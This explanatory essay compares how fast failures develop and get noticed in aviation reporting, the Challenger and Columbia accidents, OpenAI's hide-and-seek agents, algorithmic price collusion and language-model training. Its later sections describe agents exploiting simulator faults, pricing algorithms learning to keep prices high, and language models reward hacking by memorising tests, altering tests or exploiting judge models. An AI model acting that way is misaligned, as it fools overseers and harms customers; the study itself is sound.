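Reviewers have a related bias. *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes research which found that airlines learn mainly from near misses that remind them of a past accident. After less frightening ones, people can conclude that a risk is safe to take. Billings, who was on NASA's original ASRS team, argued that organizations often already have plenty of signals of failure and need to agree on how strong a signal must be before they act.

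An accident near Washington's other main airport in January 2025 bears him out. A passenger jet and an army helicopter collided, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal reports that NTSB investigators found 15,214 instances of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 a day. The chair of the NTSB said the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time.

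The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faulted the FAA for insufficient analysis and for ignoring recommendations from local controllers. The Washington Examiner reported that an investigator told the board the agency had mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. She also said that staff feared retaliation and that managers discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad. The NTSB (2026) examined six reporting systems, including ASRS, and found conflicting estimates of the number of close encounters. This is strong evidence that more reports do not by themselves produce a correction. It is weaker evidence of how many other accidents reporting has prevented, because investigators study failures much more closely than safe flights.

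### Four years of damaged seals

The shuttle program had many opportunities to check for problems. NASA held a formal readiness review before every flight, and after most flights it recovered the two solid-fuel boosters and took them apart. Each booster was built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between them. Under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage either ring. The essay *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports that engineers found damage on 14 of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last.

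The report of the presidential commission on the accident (1986) traces the reviewers' response.

| Flight | What engineers found | How NASA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded 0.053 inch of a ring about 0.28 inch thick | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of up to 0.040 inch | Acceptable, because engineers calculated a maximum of 0.090 inch and a ring with 0.095 inch missing had held in a test |
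| January 1985 | Soot beyond the first ring in two joints, after the coldest launch yet | Acceptable risk, because exposure was brief and there was a second ring |
| April 1985 | Gas had burned through the first ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the second | A formal constraint on launching, which the booster manager waived for six flights in a row |

The reasoning of early 1985 relied on the second ring as a backup, although NASA had officially stopped counting on it. In December 1982, NASA had reclassified the joint because the metal parts could move under pressure and leave the second ring unable to seal. In March 1983, it waived its requirement for a backup so that flights could continue. The officials who made the final decision to launch in January 1986 did not know about the launch constraint or the six waivers.

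On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's booster managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. A joint failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA held 23 readiness reviews in the 50 months between the first damaged ring and the accident. After the accident, it took 32 months to redesign the joint and fly again. Only the first four reviews came early enough for a redesign of that length to prevent the accident while flights continued, although any of the 23 could have prevented it if NASA had stopped flying as soon as it found the damage in a review. The time was therefore adequate only if someone was willing to ground the fleet over a fault that had not yet hurt anyone.

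### Vaughan's explanation and its critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered the best-known explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people in an organization become so used to a departure from their own standards that they stop seeing it as one. In her account, engineers and managers mostly followed the rules. When a damaged O-ring came back, they analyzed it, found a reason to consider the risk acceptable, recorded the decision and flew again. The next review started from that decision, so a little more damage seemed like a small extension of something they already understood. Some flights with O-ring damage were also followed by flights without any, which was reassuring.

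Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had mistaken an exercise of power for an effect of culture. In his view, managers under pressure to launch overrode engineers who saw the danger. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy, because giving engineers the authority to stop a launch is much quicker than changing what an agency regards as normal. The evidence seems to support Perrow's account of the final evening before the launch and Vaughan's account of the preceding years, when the engineers themselves helped write the justifications for flying.

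Other researchers doubt the idea of drift more generally. *Rasmussen and practical drift* cites Sidney Dekker's argument that departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as often as accidents, which is close to Rasmussen's point about broken rules. Erik Hollnagel goes further and describes most such variation as a gradual drift toward success, as people learn to cope with uncertainty. NASA's records partly support this objection. By 2003 the shuttle program had more than 3,000 active waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and a reviewer reading them in advance could not simply have picked out the fatal one.

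The seal damage is still better evidence than a list of broken rules would be. Engineers had measured it before the accident, it contradicted the design, and it had nearly caused both rings to fail in April 1985. Dekker's objection is stronger against using Vaughan's idea to predict accidents than against her account of this one.

### From *Challenger* to *Columbia*

After 1986, NASA redesigned the joint, moved control of the shuttle program from Houston to headquarters, created a safety office there, and put more astronauts into management. In 1987 it also set up a confidential reporting system for its own workforce, 11 years after it began running one for airlines.

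The shuttle then flew 87 times without losing a crew. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing seven astronauts.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), cameras had recorded foam loss on more than 80 percent of the flights with usable pictures. The design did not permit foam loss either, but managers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank had struck a booster. Managers declined to classify the strike as a serious anomaly and assigned a study, whose deadline slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight. The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the *Challenger* accident.

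The reforms may have worked for a time and then worn off, and some evidence supports this. During the 1990s the shuttle budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, control of the program returned to Houston, and the program funded the safety staff who were meant to check it. This decline would also be expected from Rasmussen's account, in which safety campaigns work only as long as someone keeps pushing.

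But the history of the foam suggests that some of the change never happened. Pieces came off the same part of the tank in 1990 and twice in 1992, when the reforms that followed *Challenger* were still fairly new, and NASA kept flying. The agency had corrected the joint and become much more cautious about seals, but it does not seem to have applied the lesson to another part whose failures were just as familiar. The 87 successful flights cannot show whether the culture had changed, since the shuttle's seals had also held through the 24 flights before *Challenger* was lost.

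The board's finding of a repeated cause is less independent than it looks, because Vaughan joined its staff and helped write the chapter comparing the two accidents. Arjen Boin and Paul Schulman, in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (2008), argue that the board judged NASA by a theory drawn from organizations with well-understood technology, a standard that an agency flying an experimental vehicle could hardly meet. Their criticism weakens the claim that a better culture would have prevented the loss, but it doesn't explain why managers deferred studying a strike that had happened only three months earlier.

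### What a warning needs besides time

United's pilots could report their mistake anonymously and lose nothing by it. Rodney Rocha, an engineer at NASA, had more to fear while *Columbia* was in orbit. He wanted pictures of the wing, and when managers refused to request them, he drafted a message describing the refusal as bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. The confidential reporting system had existed for 16 years by then, but witnesses need reason to believe that speaking up will help, as well as a promise that it will not harm them.

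A warning also has to reach the organization that needs it. United's notice reached only United's crews, and only the people managing the boosters knew about the launch constraint. A manager can order someone to pass on a warning within a company, but warnings between companies, or between a contractor and an agency, require a channel set up beforehand and someone at the receiving end whose job is to respond.

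An organization can receive a warning and still lose it when people leave or stop thinking about it. The FAA kept its 1970 notice to controllers in force for less than six months, and four years later its witnesses did not recall that there had been a problem. At NASA, an engineer who was 45 when *Challenger* broke up was 62 when *Columbia* did, and colleagues who had joined in the 1990s knew about the first accident only secondhand.

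## Hide-and-seek agents that found simulator flaws over millions of episodes

The space shuttle flew 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch, whereas the simulated agents that OpenAI researchers trained in 2019 played more than a thousand games of hide-and-seek every second. The agents found ways of winning that the designers had not planned, some of which exploited faults in the simulated world. The experiment is old for AI research, and its neural network had only 1.6 million parameters, but *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives enough detail to convert its episodes into hours.

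### The game and the training

Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so the other team could not move it. Each game, or episode, lasted 240 timesteps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-meter square received −10. Agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

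The agents learned by self-play, training against opponents controlled by the same network. Many computers ran games in parallel with the current network, and after each update the new version played the next games, so both teams improved together. Whenever one team found a strategy that worked, the other had to play differently to score. The "autocurriculum" of the paper's title is this series of problems that the teams set each other.

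### Six strategies, and the faults behind some of them

| Total episodes | New strategy | Expected by the designers? |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Yes |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them | Yes |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps up to the shelters and jump in | Yes |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | Yes |
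| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to the shelters | No |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | No |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also puts the fifth strategy slightly later, at almost 390 million games. The other counts come from Baker and colleagues, who had expected ramp locking to be the final stage.

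The fifth strategy was called box surfing. Agents could not move a locked ramp, but they could still climb it. The seekers learned to drag a box next to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp, step onto the box, grab it and travel across the arena on top of it. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because their feet push the crate back as hard as their hands pull it forward. The simulated agents could, because their movement action applied a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they were on the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

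Packt Hub lists three other exploits that OpenAI described. Hiders used flaws in how the simulator handled contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. In versions without a penalty for leaving the arena, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

Hiders can keep the seekers out with a legitimate defense, such as locking a ramp in a corner, or an illegitimate one, such as forcing the ramp out of the arena through a fault in the physics. Both earn the same reward. Box surfing is harder to classify because it broke no rule in the code and used the movement action exactly as the designers had written it, but they had not worked out everything the action allowed. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

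### Converting episodes into hours

Baker and colleagues report that the standard run took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth strategy, locking the ramps, or about 3.9 million episodes an hour. The table gives a lower count, 110 million, so the conversions below are approximate. They also assume a constant pace.

At that pace, the hiders began building shelters after about 6 hours and the seekers began using ramps after 26. Box surfing appeared after about four days, and the defense against it after about five. The next table shows how many games would pass between one human review and the next.

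| Time between looks | Episodes played |
|---|---|
| An 8-hour working day | 31 million |
| One night, 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. | 62 million |
| A weekend, Friday 5 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | 249 million |
| A full week | 654 million |

A reviewer who came once a week could have missed the entire sequence. A daily review would have had roughly a 1 in 9 chance of catching the stage in which the seekers used ramps and the hiders had no defense, since it lasted only 10 million episodes, or about two and a half hours. The researchers did keep a checkpoint from each of the six stages.

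The amount of simulated time is less certain because Baker and colleagues measure an episode in timesteps and do not convert it to seconds. According to a World Economic Forum article (2019), the hiders had "a few seconds" to prepare. If that means 3 to 10 seconds, a whole game lasted 7.5 to 25 seconds, and each hour of training contained roughly one to three years of continuous play.

The number of training hours also depends on the equipment and settings. Baker and colleagues found that processing more experience in each update greatly reduced the hours needed but hardly changed the number of episodes. A reviewer on a fixed schedule would therefore check the agents fewer times during the same sequence of behavior.

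### How the designers could notice an exploit

Reward was a poor measure of progress because one team's gain was the other's loss. A change in reward could not show whether both teams were improving or both had stagnated. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to stop box surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box.

The researchers also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These figures showed most of the stages clearly, but box surfing produced only a slight rise in box movement. The total distance did not show which way a box had gone or whether a seeker was standing on it, so someone had to watch the games to identify box surfing.

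Even across millions of games, a person can probably find a common exploit by watching a small random sample, because the same network controls every agent. If 1 game in 100 contains an exploit, 300 random games have about a 95 percent chance of including it, and watching them would take one or two hours. If the exploit occurs in 1 game in 100,000, the same chance would require about 300,000 games, or one to three months of watching without sleep. Hiders ran away with a box only in rare cases, so that exploit is much easier to miss than box surfing.

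A reviewer would also need to keep watching after the behavior seemed to have settled. After agents began locking the ramps, about 270 million episodes passed before the first box surfing. No new strategy appeared in that time, which was almost three days, and Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers suspected the experiment was over.

A smaller or simpler trial run might also have falsely reassured a team. In runs that used a quarter or less of the standard amount of experience per update, agents never reached the fourth strategy. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls from an otherwise standard arena, only four strategies appeared, so a team testing there would not have discovered that agents could ride boxes.

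### What it took to correct one

The designers could correct an exploit by changing the simulated world or the reward and training again. The penalty for leaving the arena, for example, corrected the reward. To fix box surfing, they could have let agents push themselves along only when on the ground. Training past the point where box surfing had appeared would then have taken about four days, or less from a saved copy. The paper does not record when anyone first noticed each exploit or how long a repair took, so the full correction lag is unknown.

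In a variant of the game, a penalty for going near the arena's outer wall delayed a surprising strategy without preventing it. The hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This strategy took 35 billion samples of experience to emerge without the penalty, 70 billion when the penalty applied only after the preparation time, and 140 billion when it applied throughout. In the last version, the hiders stayed away from the wall and used a long box to push the seekers toward the corner. The researchers had added the penalty to keep the hiders near the food, not to stop the trapping. Still, a designer who checked the last version after 100 billion samples might have concluded that the penalty had eliminated the behavior.

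In the main game, the researchers left box surfing alone, and the hiders learned to counter it 78 million episodes later, after about 20 hours. The timing of both the exploit and the counter depended on the number of episodes played, so a faster computer would have produced both sooner. But an opposing team learns to counter only what lowers its own score. The hiders had no reason to stop exploiting the physics themselves, so only a designer who noticed and disapproved could correct those faults.

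### An unusually forgiving case

The exploits could not harm anyone, and the designers could let one develop fully, study it, and start again. Alaska Airlines and NASA could never do that. The researchers were pleased to find box surfing, which made the paper more interesting. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how quickly a team would act if delay were dangerous.

Outsiders have found it harder to repeat the run. OpenAI released some saved networks, which anyone can replay, and the code that builds the arenas. But in May 2024 a user was still asking on the code's page whether anybody could reproduce the training. *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) added drone-like flight to the game and used a different training algorithm for the seekers, so it does not directly check the original episode counts.

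### An episode is not a working day

One hour of training contains about 4 to 14 years of full-time work, measured in simulated time. Counting every game as a working day would overstate this as more than 15,000 years, because each game lasts only seconds.

Even that overstates the comparison, since the agents learned so little from each game. The hiders needed 6 to 20 years of continuous play before they built shelters, which a child would probably think of doing in an afternoon. Such slow learning is normal for reinforcement learning. Google Research's *Speeding Up Reinforcement Learning with a New Physics Simulation Engine* (2021) notes that agents often need millions to billions of simulated frames to become competent at tasks as simple as walking.

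Counting changes in behavior may be fairer than counting attempts. In about five days, the agents added five strategies to their initial running and chasing. Alaska Airlines changed its greasing interval five times between March 1985 and July 1996. By this measure, the agents changed roughly 800 times as fast as the airline, rather than millions of times as fast. The comparison is still crude, because a new strategy and a new maintenance schedule are not changes of the same size, but a factor of 800 is enough to make a weekly review useless.

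### Faster simulators and real robots

Computer scientists have since made this kind of exploration much faster. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt hide-and-seek to run at over 1.9 million timesteps a second on a single graphics processor. The 2019 run averaged about 260,000, although that figure includes time spent on learning. At the newer speed, simulating all 458 million games would take about 16 hours, so most or all of the sequence could pass overnight if the learning kept pace. The Stanford course lecture *High-Throughput World Simulation for Agent Training* (2025) still uses the game as its main example and stresses how much engineering such a simulator requires.

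Controllers trained in simulation now also run on real robots. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) presents a set of training environments built on a newer version of the physics engine used for hide-and-seek, and describes controllers that were trained in simulation and transferred to four-legged robots, humanoids, robot hands and robot arms. In some manipulation tasks, a controller that worked from camera images ran on the real robot without further training.

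Running a strategy on a real robot is a good test for exploits, because a strategy that depends on faulty simulated physics will usually fail there. However, the robot can break things or hurt someone when the strategy fails.

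## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, in simulation and at petrol stations

The hide-and-seek agents could play millions of games an hour because both the players and their world were simulated. An algorithm that sets prices at a petrol station gets feedback on a price only after drivers have bought petrol or driven past. Economists have studied pricing algorithms both in simulation and at petrol stations, so we can compare how quickly similar behavior appears when each trial takes almost no time and when it takes hours.

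### High prices without an agreement

Two petrol stations at the same crossroads earn more if both charge a high price, but either can gain for a while by undercutting the other. If each station responds to any price cut with a cut of its own, undercutting becomes unprofitable and prices stay high. Owners who agree to do this are running an illegal cartel. But prices can stay just as high without any communication if each owner learns from experience that the other always responds, which economists call tacit collusion.

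Customers lose as much when software learns to keep prices high as when firms agree to do so, but the law treats the two cases differently. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that competition authorities have focused on communication between firms because collusion is hard to prove from high prices, and because people's pricing rules exist only in their heads. In most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition statutes, even if its prices then rose along with its rival's.

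A pricing algorithm can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling it to collude. Its owner scores it on profit, and it tries different prices and repeats those that earned more. The algorithm does what its owner wants, so this is not reward hacking. The harm falls on customers, whose interests are not part of the score.

### Two algorithms in a simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether fairly simple algorithms would learn to keep prices high by trial and error. It simulated a market with two firms selling similar products that each cost 1 to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's in a single round, both charge about 1.47, the competitive benchmark. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Each firm's algorithm chose among 15 prices, from slightly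 below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level.

The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. The table has one cell for each combination of a situation $s$ and a price $a$. Here the situation was the pair of prices in the previous period, so there were $15 \times 15 = 225$ situations and 3,375 cells. After each period, the algorithm updates the single cell it has just used:

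$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned and $s'$ is the new situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\delta = 0.95$ sets how much the next period counts relative to this one. To fill in the table, the algorithm must also try prices with low estimates. In period $t$ it picked a price at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, which starts at 1 and shrinks toward zero, and otherwise picked the price with the highest estimate.

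The researchers counted a run as converged when neither algorithm's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs converged. Convergence took about 400,000 periods when the algorithms explored little, an average of 850,000 in the middle of the exploration range, and several million when they explored a lot.

To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues placed the final profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit:

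$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

The average was between 0.7 and 0.9 in all the settings tested, and 0.85 in the experiment examined most closely, where each firm earned about 44 percent more than under competition. The average fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn to compete. The researchers therefore took pairs whose behavior had stabilized and forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded with a cut of its own, for instance from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the cut lost money for the firm that made it. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, so that they could not respond to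 a cut, profits fell almost to the competitive level.

### What happened at German petrol stations

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effects using the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. The data existed because Germany had required stations to report each price change in real time since August 2013. The government introduced this rule to help drivers find cheap petrol and because it was worried about tacit collusion. But as Clark and Ershov point out, the same data let an algorithm train on rivals' prices and detect every cut immediately.

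No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the economists inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behavior. For each station, they looked separately for the week with the sharpest break in how often it changed prices, in how large the changes were, and in how quickly it responded to a rival. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. Stations with a break in frequency went from about six price changes a day to nine. More than half the adoptions dated this way fell in the spring and summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

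Stations that adopt the software may also differ in other ways that affect profits, such as having better managers. To separate the software's effect from these differences, the economists predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper without knowing anything about one station's local market.

In areas with two stations, the results depended on whether both had adopted:

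| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline |
| One | No significant change |
| Both | Up 3.2 cents a liter, about 38 percent |

Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in average margin either. If the software's only effect had been to predict demand better, their margins should have risen too, so weaker competition fits the pattern much better. After both stations in an area had adopted the software, each also became more likely to respond immediately to a price cut, but no more likely to respond to an increase.

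Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, as one would expect if the software had to learn that undercutting was unprofitable.

The 38 percent figure rests on only about 100 markets where both stations adopted, out of nearly 1,300 areas with two stations. The average estimate also depends on the method for identifying adopters. Clark and Ershov describe a later version of the study that used four markers and classed about 20 percent of stations as adopters, down from about 30 percent in the 2021 version. The average effect of adoption on a station's margin rose from 9 percent to 15 percent, while the effect in small markets where every station adopted stayed close to 40 percent. The later version supports the main result, though nobody outside the companies knows which algorithms the stations were running. The economists say they know of no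 direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the firms.

### One year to respond

If the drift began when the second station adopted a pricing algorithm and ended when margins rose, the drift time was about one year. To prevent the rise, an authority would have had to notice the adoption, investigate and obtain a change within that year. A three-year inquiry, even if it opened on the day of adoption, would leave drivers paying the higher price for about two years. A late correction is still worth much more here than in the Alaska Airlines case, because it ends a continuing loss.

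Even the evidence took more than a year to appear. Assad and colleagues circulated their 2021 paper about three and a half years after the main wave of adoption, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) appeared in a journal three years later. In 2018, when margins would have begun to rise in the earliest markets, Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, reported that a decision on changing the rules required more monitoring and evidence.

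The authorities already had a nearly perfect record of prices. But they could not see which stations used algorithms, and they had little legal basis for objecting to high prices unless the stations had agreed on them. A faster inquiry would not have solved the legal problem. Clark and Ershov mention a proposal to prohibit particular pricing rules instead, since an algorithm's rule, unlike a person's, is written down in code. They also describe more than 20 US lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents. The plaintiffs in those cases make a more familiar accusation, that competing landlords used a shared supplier to coordinate.

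### From price changes to years

A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes a year. The simulated algorithms needed hundreds of times as many periods to converge. The table converts their learning times into years, first at the German average and then at one change an hour. It includes a newer algorithm tested in Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026).

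| Algorithm | Periods | Years at 9 changes a day | Years at 24 changes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, little exploration | 400,000 | 122 | 46 |
| Q-learning, middle of the range | 850,000 | 259 | 97 |
| Frick's algorithm | 50,000 | 15 | 6 |

Each of Calvano and colleagues' runs took only a few seconds of computing to simulate the equivalent of more than two centuries of petrol pricing. A station that started the same algorithm from scratch would need more than two centuries to go through the same process.

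The long wait would also be expensive, because the algorithm explores by setting prices at random. In the middle of the range, where $\beta$ is $10^{-5}$, the formula still gives a 37 percent chance of a random price after 100,000 periods, which would take a German station 30 years. Nobody loses money on bad prices in a simulation, but a real owner would, and would probably switch the software off within a week.

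The stations' software must therefore have learned in some other way, or started with a lot of knowledge. According to Clark and Ershov, developers say their algorithms train on historical data before setting prices. Frick notes that the year's delay in Germany is consistent with earlier research on people in petrol retailing, who took a couple of years to learn to coordinate. On this evidence, algorithms in a real market did not clearly learn to collude faster than people do.

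### Is Q-learning too slow to matter?

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that the simulations give no reason for alarm. They worked through a simpler market with only two possible prices and found that convergence to collusive strategies was extremely slow and often failed. They also showed that strategies which are not collusive can produce the same price war and recovery after a forced cut. This weakens the main evidence for deliberate-looking punishment, but it leaves the memory test to explain. If the high prices had nothing to do with responding to past behavior, removing the algorithms' memory should not have made such a difference.

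The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can learn to collude "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". This is because the discount factor is 0.95 per period, so profits after the first 100 periods make up only 0.6 percent of the total that the algorithm is meant to maximize. At nine price changes a day, those 100 periods last 11 days. A firm that really discounted profits this steeply would give almost no weight to profits a month away, and even less to profits 259 years away.

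The objection holds if the model is read literally. It is less convincing as a forecast, because an owner who hopes to stay in business for decades can still use software with an odd discount factor. Frick avoids the problem by having his algorithms maximize average profit, without discounting.

den Boer and colleagues' successors to the 2022 text also object that the simulated firms used the same algorithm with the same settings and started at the same moment, which in real life would suggest an agreement. The German data offer a partial answer. In most of the two-station areas where both adopted, they did so in different months, and margins still rose. But both may have bought the same software, and the data cannot show whether they did.

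Calvano and colleagues anticipated the complaint about slow learning. They point out that their algorithms began to raise profits long before they converged, so customers would notice the effect sooner than the time to full convergence suggests. They also expected better algorithms to learn faster. Q-learning has to learn about prices of 1.50 and 1.54 separately. Frick's algorithm uses neural networks, so a result at one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, and it explores more where it is less certain.

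That cut the time to about 50,000 periods, roughly a seventeenth of the Q-learning average, but made learning less reliable. Only 36 percent of simulations produced punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. If prices changed hourly, 50,000 periods would take about six years, which is still much longer than the German delay.

Slow learning can also hurt customers. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learning algorithms that keep no record of past prices and so cannot punish a rival's price cut. With enough exploration, these algorithms should eventually return to competitive prices, but the time this takes grows extremely fast as the discount factor rises. An authority that waited for prices to fall without intervention could wait a very long time.

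### Training before deployment

The most serious reply to den Boer and colleagues is that a firm can train its algorithm overnight against a simulated rival, rather than in the market, and deploy the result in the morning. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on people's willingness to hand pricing over to software, calls real-time Q-learning impractical in actual markets and uses only the strategy that the algorithm had reached after training in simulation.

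How well this works depends on how much of the training carries over. A pricing algorithm may face a different competitor from the one it trained with, much as a robot may face physics that its simulator got wrong. Calvano and colleagues took algorithms that had learned to collude with one partner, paired them with new partners, and turned off random exploration. The profit measure $\Delta$ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair.

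The new pairs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but at nine price changes a day, a tenth of 850,000 periods is still 26 years. Den Boer and colleagues also cite Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), who found that collusion broke down when they moved trained algorithms from the training environment to the market.

A language model that set prices would start with broader preparation, because its training text covers markets, price wars and cartels. It might need very few market periods to settle on high prices, or none. If so, the number of periods that Q-learning needs would be a poor guide to how fast a language model drifts, and the drift could be complete before any scheduled review after deployment.

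Algorithms that do have to learn in the market can learn only as fast as customers respond. Software can change a price every second, but it learns nothing useful until enough drivers have seen the price and decided where to fill up. Frick notes that each period must be long enough for demand to react and profits to show. A faster computer does not shorten it. Trades in financial markets follow price changes almost at once, and Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions could take place there within days or even hours. They add that their model would need substantial changes before it applied to those markets.

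Calvano and colleagues suggest that an authority that suspects collusion could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated market. Clark and Ershov also propose testing worrying algorithms in advance, to complement later investigations. Either way, the authority could simulate thousands of price cuts by a rival and see whether the algorithm punishes them. Authorities could also change when firms' price updates take effect. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) simulated two firms that update prices at random moments and found that Q-learning algorithms colluded more when their updates coincided more often. Adding random delays might therefore reduce collusion even if no one has detected it, but the evidence so far comes only from simulations.

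Testing has the same problem as offline training. An algorithm that colludes with its usual rival may look competitive against an unfamiliar one, as the re-paired algorithms did at first. A useful test would need to include the rival's algorithm and simulate enough time for the two to adapt to each other.

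## How quickly reward hacking appears when language models are trained

A language model that is learning to program gets its feedback from another program, often within seconds, while a pricing algorithm has to wait for customers. Developers can therefore put the model through tens of thousands of attempts overnight. In published experiments, reward hacking took hold after a few dozen to almost 500 training steps in some runs and never took hold in many others.

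### How a program scores a model's answers

Developers give the model a problem, such as a programming exercise, and have it write several answers. A scoring program runs each answer on test cases with known results and returns a reward. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, describe a common method, which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same problem. An answer with reward $q$ gets the weight

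$$a = \frac{q - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and answers with a negative weight less likely.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a hard problem. Fifteen fail and earn 0, while one fools the tests and earns 1. The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the trick gets a weight of about 3.9. If half the answers had passed, each passing answer would have had a weight of only 1. The weight doesn't depend on how an answer passed, so training very strongly reinforces a rare trick on a problem the model cannot solve. Once every answer passes, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing more from the problem.

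Tests cover only a limited number of the cases developers care about, so a program that memorizes the tested cases can pass. In some setups the model can also change the tests or replace the problem with an easier one. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as health advice, developers often use a second language model as a judge, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's biases.

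### Why the rise looks sudden

The cleanest measurements of speed come from a hack that researchers planted. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a research post by Prime Intellect, which offers AI training services, describes training a one-billion-parameter model to write short texts under rules such as using no commas. The researchers secretly added a reward for the word "silver". In runs where the hack spread, the share of texts containing the word rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. A hundred steps took less than 30 minutes, so the rise took about six minutes.

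Steady growth can produce this curve, even though it looks like a sudden break on a chart. If each step multiplies the odds of a hack (the ratio of hacks to other answers) by 1.26, a hack that starts in 1 percent of answers reaches 3 percent after 5 steps, 9 percent after 10, 24 percent after 15 and 50 percent after 20. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, but by step 15 anyone who glances at the answers will notice the hack. Growth in real runs is less regular.

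If growth works roughly this way, a rarer hack should still spread, but it should take longer. The company tested this with stories about an ancient forest, rewarding a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
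| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Training can reward a word only after the model has written it. If each step scored 128 stories, "Tuesday" appeared about once every five steps at first, which probably explains much of its delay. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, but six words are weak evidence for such a broad claim. A complicated exploit could be so unlikely at the start that no training run would be long enough for it to appear.

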